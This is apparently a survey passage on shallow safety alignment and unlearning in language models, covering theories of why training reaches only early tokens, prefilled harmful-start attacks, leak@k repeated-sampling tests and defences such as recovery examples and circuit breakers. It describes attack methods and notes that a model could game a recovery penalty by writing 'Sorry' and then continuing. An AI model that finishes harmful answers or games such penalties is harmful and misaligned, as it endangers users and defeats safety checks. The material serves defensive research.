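To connect the gradient to the KL curve, Young assumes that λ is small and that each position has its own parameters. The KL divergence at position t is then at most of the order of λ² × I_t. Low harm information therefore implies low divergence, but divergence can also be low where harm information is high.

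Neither assumption describes safety training well. In the example where the first token determines the outcome, λ is large, at 6. The approximation gives a KL divergence of 3.8 at the first token, while the true value is 0.35.

Transformers also use the same weights at every position, so a change that makes the first token safer can alter later predictions too. Young finds in an appendix that this can raise the divergence beyond the horizon above zero. Young still predicts that these late changes won't make the model safer. Partway through a harmful answer, an aligned model should differ from its base model but be no more likely than the base model to start refusing.

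The proof doesn't establish that prediction. It shows that the late changes are uncorrelated with expected harm, but expected harm is constant beyond the horizon, so nothing could correlate with it. Because the model uses the same weights at every position, some of the tendency to refuse might well carry over to later tokens. When Qi and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B-Chat on answers that had begun harmfully, the share it completed harmfully levelled off at 57 percent, so more than 40 percent were still not harmful. Without the same figure for the base model, however, it isn't clear how much of this is due to safety training.

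### A penalty for failing to recover

Young proposes adding a recovery penalty to the objective, which gives later positions a signal of their own:

μ × E_Q[Σₜ γ^(t−1) × (1 − P(R | y₁ … y_{t−1}))]

R is a set of recovery tokens, such as "Sorry". Q is a distribution of harmful partial answers, μ sets the strength of the penalty, and γ, which is at most 1, makes the penalty fade with depth. Because the partial answers come from Q rather than the model, the training signal remains even after the model stops writing harmful openings.

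Beyond the harm horizon, the penalty at the optimum adds μγ^(t−1) to the log-odds of a recovery token at position t. With μ = 5 and γ = 1, a recovery probability of 0.01 in the base model rises to 0.60 at every position. With γ = 0.9, the addition shrinks to 0.61 by the 21st token, where the same base probability rises only to 0.018. Deep in a harmful answer, the base model might give recovery a probability of one in a million, and raising that to one half would require adding 13.8 to the log-odds.

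These figures are calculated as if the model generated each partial answer in Q equally often. Young notes that the effect would be stronger on harmful text that the model rarely generates, because the KL penalty gives such text little weight.

The penalty gives a theoretical reason to train on answers that switch from harm to refusal, a method researchers had already found to work. However, a model could avoid the penalty by writing "Sorry" and then continuing the harmful answer. Young also points out that stopping midway may sometimes be worse than finishing an answer and adding context.

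### Autoregressive consistency

The zero-gradient theorem doesn't cover SFT, which raises the probability of every token in a demonstrated refusal, whether or not that token affects harm. Lyu and colleagues offer an explanation that covers both SFT and DPO. A base model has autoregressive consistency on an answer if, after some position, it gives each next token a probability above 1 − ε, for an arbitrarily small ε. After "I cannot fulfill", for example, the base model can largely continue the refusal by itself. SFT therefore changes the probabilities of these later tokens little, because its gradient on a token shrinks as the token becomes more probable.

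The formal argument uses the way softmax responds to its logits. Raising token i's logit slightly changes its own probability at the rate pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and the probability of any other token j at the rate −pᵢpⱼ. If one token has a probability above 1 − ε, the squares of all these rates add up to less than 2ε. Each late token therefore adds less than

C × √(2ε) / (1 − ε)

to the SFT gradient, where C limits how strongly the logits depend on the weights. DPO's gradient consists of the same kind of terms, for both the refusal and the harmful answer, so a similar limit applies. The argument also has an advantage over Young's basic KL result. When softmax is nearly certain, a small change in the weights hardly moves its output, even if the pressure for that change came from another position. It therefore doesn't need separate parameters for each position.

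With ε = 0.01, the limit is 0.14C. But the two base models that Lyu and colleagues measured gave later tokens an average probability of only about 0.5. At ε = 0.5, the limit is 2C. A log-probability's gradient with respect to the logits is never longer than √2, so a limit of 1.41C holds for any token, however predictable. At realistic probabilities, the theorem's limit is looser than this general one and so adds no constraint.

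The push on a token's logit is still half as strong at a probability of 0.5 as at a probability near zero. But a refusal can run to hundreds of tokens, and the combined push on the later ones could easily exceed the push on the first few.

Lyu and colleagues accept that their measurements support only a weaker version of the assumption. They argue that 0.5 is high for open-ended text, where many wordings work equally well. A different argument may still support the explanation for SFT. The average push on a token's logit is the difference between how often the token comes next in the demonstrations and the probability the model gives it. If the base model already continues refusals much as people do, the pushes from different demonstrations cancel out, even if each token is hard to predict.

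### Incomplete learning

Bach and colleagues attribute shallow alignment to gradients that weaken over the course of the answer. Later tokens depend on longer stretches of text, which in their view dilutes the gradient. Early tokens also influence all the predictions that follow, so many terms of the loss contribute to their gradients. Training therefore transforms early predictions but only partly changes later ones, which they call incomplete learning.

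The least convincing explanation is that gradients weaken along the answer. Attention connects each position directly to every earlier one, so a late token's loss doesn't have to pass through a longer chain to reach the weights. Bach and colleagues define a measure of gradient size at each position, but their experiments look at output probabilities instead. Qi and colleagues measured gradients by position while fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful answers, and found that both the gradients and the loss were largest at the first few tokens. An aligned model gives harmful openings a very low probability, so one would expect large gradients at those tokens even if gradients didn't weaken along the answer.

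Base-favoured tokens are by definition tokens whose probability fell during training, and any change to a distribution lowers some probabilities. Bach and colleagues treat these tokens as a sign of incomplete learning, but a high count is better evidence that training changed the model's predictions than that it failed to.

Their remedy trains the aligned model further on harmful answers and penalises large logits for the base model's 100 most likely tokens at each position. The model is also trained to match a teacher whose logits are 1.2 times the aligned model's minus 0.2 times the base model's, which exaggerates the effect of the original safety training. The table gives the attack success rate when an answer had already begun harmfully, and accuracy on MMLU, both in percent.

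| Model | Attack success before | After | MMLU before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.0 | 0.5 | 45.0 | 44.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.1 | 14.8 | 68.0 | 68.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 85.9 | 44.3 | 71.8 | 71.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.1 | 16.4 | 73.0 | 72.7 |

The defence works well on three of the four models and barely lowers MMLU scores. But its success is weak evidence about the cause, because training on the later parts of harmful answers should help regardless of what made the alignment shallow. On Llama-2, simply adding late refusals to the data, as Qi and colleagues had done, lowered the rate to 0.8 percent.

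### Preference signals in the first half of an answer

Another possibility is that the judgements themselves depend mostly on how an answer begins. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, cut both answers in every preference pair to their first 50, 40, 33 or 25 percent and trained reward models on what was left. The table shows how often (in percent) these reward models picked the better answer in the safety part of RewardBench, a standard benchmark.

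| Preference data | Full answers | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 82.2 | 80.7 | 79.5 | 81.6 | 80.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 74.2 | 76.3 | 78.5 | 73.8 | 67.6 |
| RLHFlow | 67.3 | 66.2 | 64.4 | 59.9 | 60.8 |
| SHP | 79.1 | 80.5 | 78.3 | 77.0 | 75.9 |

Half of each answer was about as useful as the whole. Language models wrote the answers in the first three datasets, which might have concentrated the differences near the start, because models write each token to fit the ones before it. But the pattern was much the same in SHP, where people wrote the answers.

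DPO gave similar results. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on full answers raised its length-adjusted win rate against a fixed opponent from 21.5 to 24.9 percent. Training on only the first half of each answer raised it to 25.2 percent. Training on only the first quarter gave 21.1 percent, no better than before training.

A quarter of an answer is usually far more than five tokens. If that much text was too little for DPO to improve the model, the preference signal in general data can't be mainly in the opening words. Refusals may be different, since "I cannot" immediately shows that the model is refusing, but the study didn't test pairs of refusals and harmful answers separately. Its results also don't show that the second halves of answers are uninformative. A good answer tends to be good throughout, so training on the second halves alone might work too.

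The same researchers measured the KL divergence between a DPO model and the SFT model it came from on ordinary instructions. It was again highest at the first tokens and then fell. Both models had already learned to chat, so differences between chat and base models can't explain the decline. Preference training seems to concentrate on early tokens even when safety isn't involved, which favours a general cause over one specific to refusals.

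### Telling the explanations apart

The accounts are partly compatible because they concern different kinds of training. Young's theorem describes training on a model's own answers, as in RLHF, while Lyu and colleagues analyse SFT and DPO on fixed data. Most chat models go through both stages, so researchers can't tell from a released model which stage made its alignment shallow. They could separate the effects of the two stages by training copies of one base model with a single method each and measuring the KL curve for every copy.

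Another test is to move the decision to refuse. If gradients weakened with position alone, the divergence should peak at the start wherever the decision falls. In the *ShallowDefend* model, which assesses a request first, it peaks near the decision instead, which counts against that explanation. Overwriting the decision made replies safer or less safe, depending on the direction of the change, so the decision influences what follows. These results fit both harm information and autoregressive consistency, because the decision token affects harm and is also hard to predict. The training also made the replies after the decision more robust, which would be unexpected if the harm horizon fell exactly at the decision.

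Tokens that are hard to predict but irrelevant to harm, such as those that decide between two equally polite phrases late in a refusal, would be more informative. Under Young's theorem, they contribute nothing to the harm gradient, but under autoregressive consistency they can still produce a sizeable gradient in SFT unless the model's probabilities already match the data.

Testing Young's prediction about shared weights requires measuring both the KL divergence between the aligned model and its base model and each model's probability of starting to refuse, using the same harmful partial answers. If the aligned model were more likely than the base model to start refusing late in an answer, the changes there would not be incidental to safety, contrary to what Young supposes. If it were no more likely to refuse, a high divergence at late tokens would be poor evidence of deep alignment.

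## What repeated sampling shows that a single answer hides

A model can refuse a harmful request in a test and still answer it on a later attempt. Many tests record only one answer per request, often by greedy decoding. Sampling many answers to the same request shows how likely the unwanted ones still are. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, tested a model that had been trained with NPO to forget a set of facts. Under greedy decoding, it gave the supposedly forgotten answer to 19 percent of questions. When sampled 128 times per question, it gave that answer at least once for 75 percent. However, a model that had never seen the facts reached 62 percent, so a correct answer among many samples does not always mean that the model remembered it.

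### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If a model gives a harmful answer to a request with probability p, the chance of seeing at least one in n independent samples is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Probability per answer | 64 samples | 128 samples | 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 47% | 72% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 6% | 12% | 64% |
| 0.01% | 0.6% | 1.3% | 10% |

Results from greedy decoding can show zero harm in every row of a results table, because greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token and so misses any harmful answer that includes a less probable one.

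The formula applies to a single request, and an average over many requests can hide different risks. Suppose a model gives harmful answers 1 percent of the time on average. If every request has a 1 percent chance, drawing 64 samples per request will produce at least one harmful answer for about 47 percent of requests. If the model always gives harmful answers to the same 1 percent of requests and always refuses the others, the figure stays at 1 percent however many samples a tester draws.

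Greedy decoding can also miss answers that sampling produces fairly often. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a 50-token passage that Pythia 12B had memorised. At one position the correct token was only the model's second choice, so greedy decoding took another token and diverged from the passage. Sampling reproduced the whole passage with probability 16.2 percent.

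Hayes and colleagues calculated the probability that a model will produce a known text without sampling, by multiplying the probabilities the model gives to each token. This takes one pass through the model, and on 250 passages it agreed with the results of drawing 1,000 samples for each. But the method covers only one exact wording, and a harmful answer can be worded in many ways, so testers usually have to sample answers and judge them.

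### From one request to a whole service

Many users sending one request each can have the same effect as one user trying many times. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give the chance that n different requests produce at least one harmful answer as

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

where pᵢ is the probability for request i. A million requests with a one-in-a-million chance each have a 63 percent chance of producing a harmful answer.

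A developer can't test that many requests before release, so Jones and colleagues extrapolate from a small set. They estimate p for each test request and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p). For the riskiest requests, this score rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of requests, so they fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

The experiments tested this forecasting method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using two Claude models from 2024 and their base models. When forecasting the risk at 90,000 requests from a sample of 900, 86 percent of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Most of the experiments measured the probability of a prewritten answer or a keyword in it, which takes less computation than judging sampled answers but is a less direct measure of actual harm. Forecasts based on ten requests also depend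 heavily on which requests are in the test set.

### What a number of safe answers can prove

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, turn sampled answers into an upper limit on the risk. Suppose S of n answers leak forbidden information. The limit is the leak probability at which S or fewer leaks would occur only a fraction α of the time. If there are no leaks at all, it is

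p_max = 1 − α^(1/n)

At 99 percent confidence (α = 0.01), one safe answer shows only that the leak probability is at most 99 percent. Sixty-four safe answers lower the limit to 6.9 percent, and 1,024 lower it to 0.45 percent.

Some leaks are partial, so Scholten and colleagues also handle scores between 0 and 1. They limit the chance that the next answer will score above a threshold x:

Pr(score > x) ≤ (share of sampled answers above x) + √(ln(1/α) / 2n)

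With 1,024 answers and α = 0.01, the added margin is 4.7 percentage points, so this version can't show that the probability of a leak is below 4.7%, even if no sampled answer leaks.

Both guarantees hold only for one fixed request under one decoding setting, and only if the judge scoring the answers makes no mistakes. If a tester computes separate 99 percent limits for 100 requests, about one of the true probabilities could exceed its limit.

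When Scholten and colleagues tested a Llama-2 model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter, greedy decoding suggested that the unlearning had worked. But when they sampled 1,024 answers per question, the upper limit on the leak probability was above 10 percent for 38 percent of the questions. With that many samples, a 10 percent limit corresponds to an observed leak rate of about 8 percent.

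The paper also sampled 1,024 answers to each of 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, using Phi-1.5, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B-Instruct. A classifier estimated how likely each answer was to be harmful. In all three models, greedy decoding made the risk look lower than sampling did. The paper presents this as a test of aligned models, but Phi-1.5 is a base model, so its result provides little evidence about safety training.

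The test may still have missed rare harmful answers because it used top-p sampling with p = 0.9. At each step, this method samples only from the most probable tokens, taking just enough of them to reach a combined probability of at least 90 percent. If "Sorry" has probability 0.98 and "Sure" has 0.02, the method never picks "Sure".

### Reducing the variety of answers

Scholten and colleagues' remedy is to make the model less random on questions it should have forgotten. They add two terms to an ordinary unlearning loss:

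L = L_unlearn + λ_f × H_forget + λ_r × H_retain

H is the average entropy of the next-token distribution, which is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when all tokens are equally likely. A positive λ_f trains the model to concentrate probability on fewer answers to forgotten questions. A small negative λ_r keeps answers to other questions varied. The system also switches to greedy decoding whenever the model's average confidence in its top tokens exceeds 0.9.

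On TOFU, stronger entropy training brought the variation in leakage close to zero. It usually had little effect on general ability, although in one setting the utility score fell from 0.503 to 0.469. The method requires the unlearning loss to have already made the top answer safe, because otherwise the entropy term would concentrate probability on the leak. Even then, it makes the other answers unlikely without removing what produces them.

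### The worst of k answers

Leak@k measures what a persistent user might find. A judge or an automatic measure gives each sampled answer a score S from 0 (no leak) to 1 (complete leak), and the metric is the expected highest score among k answers:

leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, Sₖ)]

The simplest estimate is to draw k answers and take the highest score, but it varies a lot from one draw to the next. Reisizadeh and colleagues instead draw n answers, usually 200, and average the highest score over every possible group of k. For yes-or-no scores with c leaks, this gives

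1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. With four answers, one of them a leak, three of the six possible pairs contain the leak, so the estimate of leak@2 is 0.5. Putting the observed rate of 1/4 into the earlier formula gives 0.44, and estimates made that way are too low on average.

An estimate of zero for a single question doesn't rule out leaks. If none of 200 answers leaks, the true leak probability could still be as high as 2.3 percent at 99 percent confidence, and at that rate a user drawing 128 answers would have a 95 percent chance of finding a leak. Averaging over hundreds of questions makes the overall estimate much steadier. Across 25 repeats of one TOFU measurement, the standard deviation at k = 128 was only 0.7 percentage points.

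### Results on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP

The TOFU tests used Llama-3.2-1B and 400 questions about the fictitious authors. A separate model judged whether each answer implied the correct one. The table gives the estimated percentage of questions with at least one leak among k answers sampled from the full distribution at temperature 1. The last column gives the average score on questions the model should still answer.

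| Model | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 64 | k = 128 | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8 | 63.5 | 84.4 | 88.6 | 36.9 |
| Retrained without the facts | 16.9 | 38.0 | 56.5 | 62.2 | 38.2 |
| Gradient difference | 26.1 | 57.0 | 78.6 | 83.5 | 36.4 |
| NPO | 20.6 | 47.6 | 69.2 | 74.5 | 36.9 |
| NPO with entropy term | 24.6 | 51.4 | 71.2 | 76.4 | 37.7 |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9 | 30.7 | 49.6 | 55.2 | 35.0 |
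| LoUK | 4.9 | 20.4 | 48.0 | 60.2 | 37.7 |
| PMC | 1.0 | 4.7 | 12.3 | 14.9 | 23.5 |
| RULE | 0.1 | 0.6 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 39.7 |

BLUR-NPO is an unlearning method that changes how NPO balances forgetting against retaining. LoUK is another unlearning method. PMC trains the model on its own answers that a preference model scores highly.

Leakage rises with the number of samples, k, for every method, but more slowly than it would if all questions were equally risky. If they were, NPO's single-answer leak rate of 20.6 percent would produce at least one leak on about 97 percent of questions within 16 samples. The measured figure was 56 percent, so the model must leak often on some questions and hardly ever on others.

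The average rate hides this pattern because two opposite changes nearly cancel out. For NPO, the rate was 19.0 percent under greedy decoding and 20.5 percent per sampled answer. But under sampling, questions that had been safe under greedy decoding leaked 10.7 percent of the time, while those that had leaked did so only 62.4 percent of the time.

Here, NPO leaked slightly more with the entropy term that Scholten and colleagues proposed than without it. This is not a full test of their method, because Reisizadeh and colleagues don't mention the switch to greedy decoding, and they trained this version with a tenth of the learning rate they used for the other methods.

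On MUSE, the score is the share of the correct answer's keywords that appear in the best of k answers. It rose from 23 percent at k = 1 to 94 percent at k = 128 for NPO, and from 12 to 79 percent for BLUR-NPO.

On the biology questions of WMDP, a model treated with RMU also leaked more as k grew, whereas NPO's accuracy stayed at 26 percent. But NPO had badly damaged the model. Given "I don't know" as a fifth option, the NPO model chose it 94 percent of the time, and without options it often wrote gibberish. Multiple choice also suits repeated sampling poorly, because a model choosing at random among four options has a 99 percent chance of hitting the right one within 16 attempts.

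Top-p affected leakage more than temperature did. On TOFU, a top-p of 0.2 kept leakage nearly constant as the number of samples, k, grew, even at temperature 1. At that setting, the model often has only one token to choose from, so sampling is almost greedy. With top-p at 1, leakage rose with k even at a temperature of 0.2. A company that runs a model can therefore reduce rare leaks through its decoding settings, but only on its own service.

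### Why one early token can release the rest

To see how the leaks begin, Reisizadeh and colleagues sampled 500 answers per question from an unlearned model on MUSE. One forgotten answer was the price of a driving test, £45.50. After the pound sign, the model gave the correct first digit an average probability of 0.18, and later tokens of the price 0.64 and 0.86. These averages come from only two leaking answers, but the pattern resembles shallow alignment.

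As with DPO, training can lower NPO's loss by making only the first token of the unwanted answer unlikely. Greedy decoding then never picks that token, but sampling occasionally does, and the model predicts each later token from text that already contains the beginning of the answer.

Suppose a model starts a harmful answer with probability 0.001 and, once it has started, finishes it with probability 0.9. A thousand samples then have a 59 percent chance of including the full answer. If training also gave the model a 50 percent chance of abandoning the answer at each of ten later tokens, the probability of the full answer would fall to about one in a million per sample, and the chance that a thousand samples include it would fall to 0.1 percent.

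### Training on the model's own leaks

Ordinary unlearning uses a fixed forget set, so it may suppress one wording and leave others likely. Reisizadeh and colleagues' method, Robust Unlearning under Leak@k (RULE), looks for those other wordings in the model's own output. After a first round of ordinary unlearning, it repeats three steps:

1. The model generates several answers to each question in the forget and retain sets.
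2. An automatic measure picks out the answers to forget-set questions that leak, which join the forget set. Correct answers to the other questions join the retain set.
3. The model trains on both enlarged sets.

On TOFU, three rounds with 20 answers per forgotten question reduced leak@128 to 4.1 percent, and the model did slightly better than the original on questions it should still answer. The whole process took about two hours.

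RULE was much less successful on MUSE. It started from the BLUR-NPO model and reduced the score at k = 128 from 79 to 68 percent, but raised the single-answer score from 12 to 15 percent. The score on retained material also fell, from 24 to 20 percent.

Differences in the training sets may explain much of the gap. On TOFU, RULE trains on the same 400 questions that the test uses. On MUSE, GPT-4o wrote the training questions from the news articles, and the researchers checked that none overlapped with the test. The MUSE result is therefore the better guide to how RULE would perform on new questions.

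Making facts harder to read from a model's internal activations has not prevented leaks under repeated sampling either. Reisizadeh and colleagues later introduced PARS, which trains a model against probes designed to recover the forgotten material. Models trained with PARS still had a leak@64 of 73.7 percent on TOFU and 80.6 percent on MUSE. The researchers did not compare PARS with RULE.

### What counts as a leak

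Leakage is meaningful only in comparison with a retrained model, because a model that was not trained on the forgotten facts can still produce them. The retrained model in the TOFU table answered 62.2 percent of questions correctly at least once in 128 attempts. Some questions, such as which genre an author writes in, have few plausible answers. On MUSE, a retrained model even produced the number of a new bus route within 64 samples.

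By that standard, NPO's 74.5 percent is 12 points too high. The original model scored 26 points above the retrained one, so NPO removed only about half of the excess. BLUR-NPO and LoUK scored below the retrained model on TOFU, so *Leak@k*'s general conclusion that current methods fail to forget is too strong for those results. A model with a below-baseline average could still remember individual facts, so a fair test would compare it with the retrained model question by question.

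RULE's 4.1 percent is too far below the baseline for its model to be behaving like one that never learned the facts. The model seems to avoid the correct answers, including ones it might otherwise have guessed. This is harmless if the aim is to keep dangerous information from users, but more worrying for private information, because an answer that the model conspicuously avoids could itself be a clue.

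Greater randomness in a model's answers can also raise the score without any extra knowledge. In the PARS study, the RMU model's leak@64 on TOFU rose from 84.3 percent before unlearning to 96.7 percent after it. Unlearning can't have taught the model the facts, so the increase most likely came from more lucky guesses among more varied answers.

A model is less likely to reproduce a long passage by chance. Hayes and colleagues tested Pythia 2.8B on 50-token passages from emails in its training data and from emails outside it. For 4.4 percent of the training passages and 0.3 percent of the others, the model had at least a 90 percent chance of reproducing the passage within 500,000 attempts.

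Sampling more answers raises the chance of a false alarm as well as the chance of finding a real leak. A judge that wrongly flags 1 percent of safe answers, independently each time, has a 72 percent chance of raising at least one false alarm in 128 answers. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) sampled 100 answers to each of 50 harmful requests, which were not altered to get around safety training. A test that searched for refusal phrases found at least one harmful answer for every request, while two other automatic judges found one for 80 and 50 percent of requests, and manual inspection for about 42 percent. Repeated sampling did expose real failures, but the choice of judge more than doubled the reported rate.

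Attack success rates measured with different numbers of attempts are not comparable. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out that anyone can raise an attack's success rate by sampling more often and counting the best result. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends choosing the number of attempts before the test and reporting the whole curve of success rate against number of attempts.

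Using the highest score also assumes that the user can recognise the right answer. Someone guessing a password can check each candidate, but someone with 64 conflicting sets of technical instructions may be unable to tell which one works. In such cases, leak@k can overstate the danger of a rare correct answer.

### Edited models

No published study appears to have measured leak@k for models edited with ROME, MEMIT, DINM or EVA. The closest evidence is the output-only test by Patil and colleagues, who sampled 20 answers per question, spread across several rewordings. On CounterFact, the test recovered 49 percent of the answers deleted with MEMIT and 29 percent of those deleted with ROME.

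Rewording probably contributed more to the ROME result than repetition. With the original wording, the edited model gave the empty reply an average probability of about 99.6 percent. That left at most 0.4 percent for the deleted answer, so twenty samples would have included it in at most 8 percent of cases. The success rate also levelled off at around 20 candidates, whereas leakage from the unlearned models was still rising at 128.

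DINM and EVA lack even this indirect evidence. Their papers report how often each defence fails across many requests, but a low average failure rate doesn't show whether repeating a single request would eventually produce a harmful answer.

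## Training that reaches later tokens and survives further fine-tuning

Ordinary safety training changes little beyond the first few tokens of a harmful answer, so a model that starts such an answer often continues it. Qi and colleagues used only 256 harmful requests to train Llama-2-7B-Chat to recover from a harmful start. When the first 40 tokens were harmful, the share of answers the model completed harmfully fell from 57.0 to 4.5 percent. Later methods protect other positions in the answer or check it as the model writes. But further fine-tuning can undo safety training within a few steps, and defences against such fine-tuning work only if whoever fine-tunes the model applies them.

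### Safety recovery examples

A safety recovery example is a harmful request followed by the first part of a harmful answer and then, abruptly, a refusal. This supplies the late refusals that ordinary training data lacks. The training loss is

L = α × E[−ln P(r | x, h₁ … hₖ)] + (1 − α) × E[−ln P(y′ | x′)]

Here x is a harmful request, h₁ … hₖ are the first k tokens of a harmful answer, and r is a refusal. The model learns to predict the refusal but not the harmful text before it. In the second term, x′ is an ordinary request and y′ is the original model's answer to it. Training on these answers helps preserve the model's normal behaviour. Qi and colleagues set α to 0.2. They set k to zero half the time, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise drew it at random from 1 to 100.

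The loss acts mostly on token positions where earlier safety training had little effect. Suppose the model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.98 at the start of its answer but only 0.01 after ten harmful tokens. The loss on that word is then 0.02 at the start and 4.6 after the ten tokens. Young's recovery penalty would also act on these later positions.

The researchers had no access to Meta's original training data, so they trained the finished chat model further. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers before and after this further training.

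| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful start of 5 tokens | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Harmful start of 10 tokens | 51.5 | 2.9 |
| Harmful start of 20 tokens | 56.1 | 3.4 |
| Harmful start of 40 tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Automated prompt attack, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| Automated prompt attack, AdvBench requests | 65.6 | 19.0 |
| Worst of many sampled answers, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9 | 11.3 |

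The trained model also diverged much more from the base model at the later tokens of harmful answers, so the training reached them. The model lost little general ability. Its win rate against an older OpenAI model on ordinary instructions fell from 51.8 to 49.5 percent.

The tests with harmful starts may miss some failures. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful. The researchers also sampled with a top-p of 0.6, which can hide rare harmful continuations.

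Recovery also weakens when the harmful text is much longer than in training. In their work on any-depth alignment, Zhang and colleagues tested a version of Gemma-2-9B trained this way on harmful starts of 500 tokens, five times as long as the longest in Qi and colleagues' recipe. It refused to continue 47 to 61 percent of the time, depending on the set of requests. The original model refused at most 1.3 percent of the time, so some of the protection carried over to the longer starts.

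### Recovery at any position

Recovery examples put the harmful text at the start of the answer, but a model can also turn harmful after a long, well-established refusal. Lyu and colleagues therefore introduced adversarial safety alignment, which trains the model to recover at any position. For each request, the method considers 32 points in a refusal where the answer could go wrong and gives each a score:

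Φ = H − R

H is the average log-probability per token that the current model gives to a harmful continuation from that point. R is the same average for whichever of four short refusals is most likely under the model. If H is −1 and R is −3 at one point, Φ is 2. If they are −2 and −1.5 at another, Φ is −0.5. The method picks the point where Φ is 2, because the model favours the harmful continuation more strongly there, and trains the model to refuse from that point. Because the scores come from the current model, the training keeps targeting its weak points as they change, much as RULE trains on a model's latest leaks.

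Lyu and colleagues compared this method with their own version of recovery training on three models. The table gives the attack success rate in percent for the longest harmful text they tested, which was 100 tokens.

| Model | Harm partway, recovery examples | Harm partway, adversarial | Harm at start, recovery examples | Harm at start, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 34.3 | 5.9 | 20.9 | 21.2 |
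| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 35.3 | 10.4 | 29.0 | 23.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 24.8 | 6.6 | 22.6 | 29.2 |

Adversarial training did far better than recovery examples on harm that begins partway through a response, which it was trained on. When the harm came at the start, neither method was consistently better. The comparison may also understate how well recovery examples work. Lyu and colleagues always used 50 harmful tokens in training, whereas Qi and colleagues varied the number up to 100, which would probably have helped in this test.

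The new training also protected Llama-2 against four automated prompt attacks, reducing the success rate of the strongest from 34.5 to 2.5 percent. These experiments measured only harmful answers, not how many harmless requests the model now refuses.

### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers, a method from 2024, train on the model's internal states instead of its words. In simplified form, the loss is

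L = a × E_harm[max(0, cos(h(t), h₀(t)))] + b × E_retain[‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖]

As in the formula for RMU, h(t) and h₀(t) are the new and original internal vectors, and a and b balance the two terms. The first term pushes the vectors for harmful answers towards right angles with their original directions, where the cosine is 0. The second term keeps the vectors for harmless text where they were. RMU instead pushes the vectors for hazardous text towards one fixed random direction, and REPO makes the vectors for toxic text resemble those for harmless text.

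The first term applies throughout a harmful answer, so the protection doesn't depend on how the answer begins. But this term doesn't teach the model to refuse, and a model that starts a harmful answer may switch to nonsense partway through.

Much of the comparative evidence comes from researchers testing rival methods. In tests of the editing method EVA, circuit breakers stopped most attacks on Vicuna-7B but reduced its conversational ability. *ShallowDefend* reports tests of a related method, X-Boundary, on harmful requests spread over several messages. X-Boundary raised the average share of safe answers from 59.9 to 86.3 percent in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but only from 46.1 to 64.6 percent in Qwen3-8B.

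### Checking or revising an answer as the model writes it

Some defences don't change the model's weights and act only while it is answering. Zhang and colleagues' method uses the marker that opens the model's turn in a conversation, where safety training has taught the model to refuse. At regular intervals, the system inserts the marker again in a temporary copy of the text so far. One version then lets the model write up to 20 tokens and stops the answer if those tokens contain a refusal. The other applies a linear classifier to the model's internal state at the marker.

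When Gemma-2-9B's answers began with 500 harmful tokens, the first version stopped 79 to 94 percent of them and the classifier stopped at least 99.7 percent. The first version also works on models whose internal states outsiders can't read. Claude Sonnet 4 normally refused less than 25 percent of the time after 100 harmful tokens, but with the added marker it refused over 95 percent of the time even after 500.

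The classifier also cut the success rate of automated prompt attacks on Gemma from over 50 percent to 2 percent. In that test, the system checked the answer every 25 tokens, and a single warning at any point counted as a successful defence. The researchers acknowledge that some harmful text could therefore have reached the user before a warning.

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space*, revise the whole answer at once. Their method, SEA, aims for answers that are probable under the RLHF optimum. It starts from the logits of a draft answer and repeatedly adjusts them, with some random noise, in the direction that raises the logarithm of that probability, which is, apart from a constant,

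ln P_ref(y) + r(y)/β

SEA then converts the adjusted logits into text. It can change the beginning of an answer in response to what comes later, whereas ordinary decoding fixes each token before choosing the next.

For one harmful request, the KL divergence between the revised and draft answers was about 5 for most positions and close to 8 for some later ones, so the change was spread over the whole answer. These values aren't directly comparable with the ones for aligned and base models, which come from comparing two models on the same fixed text.

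SEA cut harmful answers to AdvBench requests from 66.0 to 5.6 percent in a 1-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 model without safety training. Choosing the best of 64 sampled answers with the same reward model lowered the rate only to 43.9 percent. When Yuan and colleagues removed the reward model from SEA, the rate still fell to 19.6 percent, so much of the improvement came from other parts of the procedure. In a smaller test where answers were given harmful starts, the instruction-tuned version of the model gave no harmful answers to 50 requests.

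### Making the decision explicit

*ShallowDefend* trains the model to write a short assessment of what the user wants, then an explicit decision to comply or refuse, and only then its reply. It doesn't try to spread safety over the answer itself. Reinforcement learning gives a reward of 1 if the decision is right for that conversation and the reply isn't empty, and 0 otherwise. The researchers know in advance which training conversations are harmful, so they don't need another model to judge the replies. A second version uses a judge and also lets the model steer the user towards something safe.

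Training with the simple reward raised the average share of safe answers on five multi-message tests from 59.9 to 90.4 percent in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 46.1 to 93.4 percent in Qwen3-8B. Instructing the untrained models to use the same format raised it to 66.3 and 71.8 percent. The trained models did worst on conversations written by human testers, where 58.5 and 75.2 percent of answers were safe.

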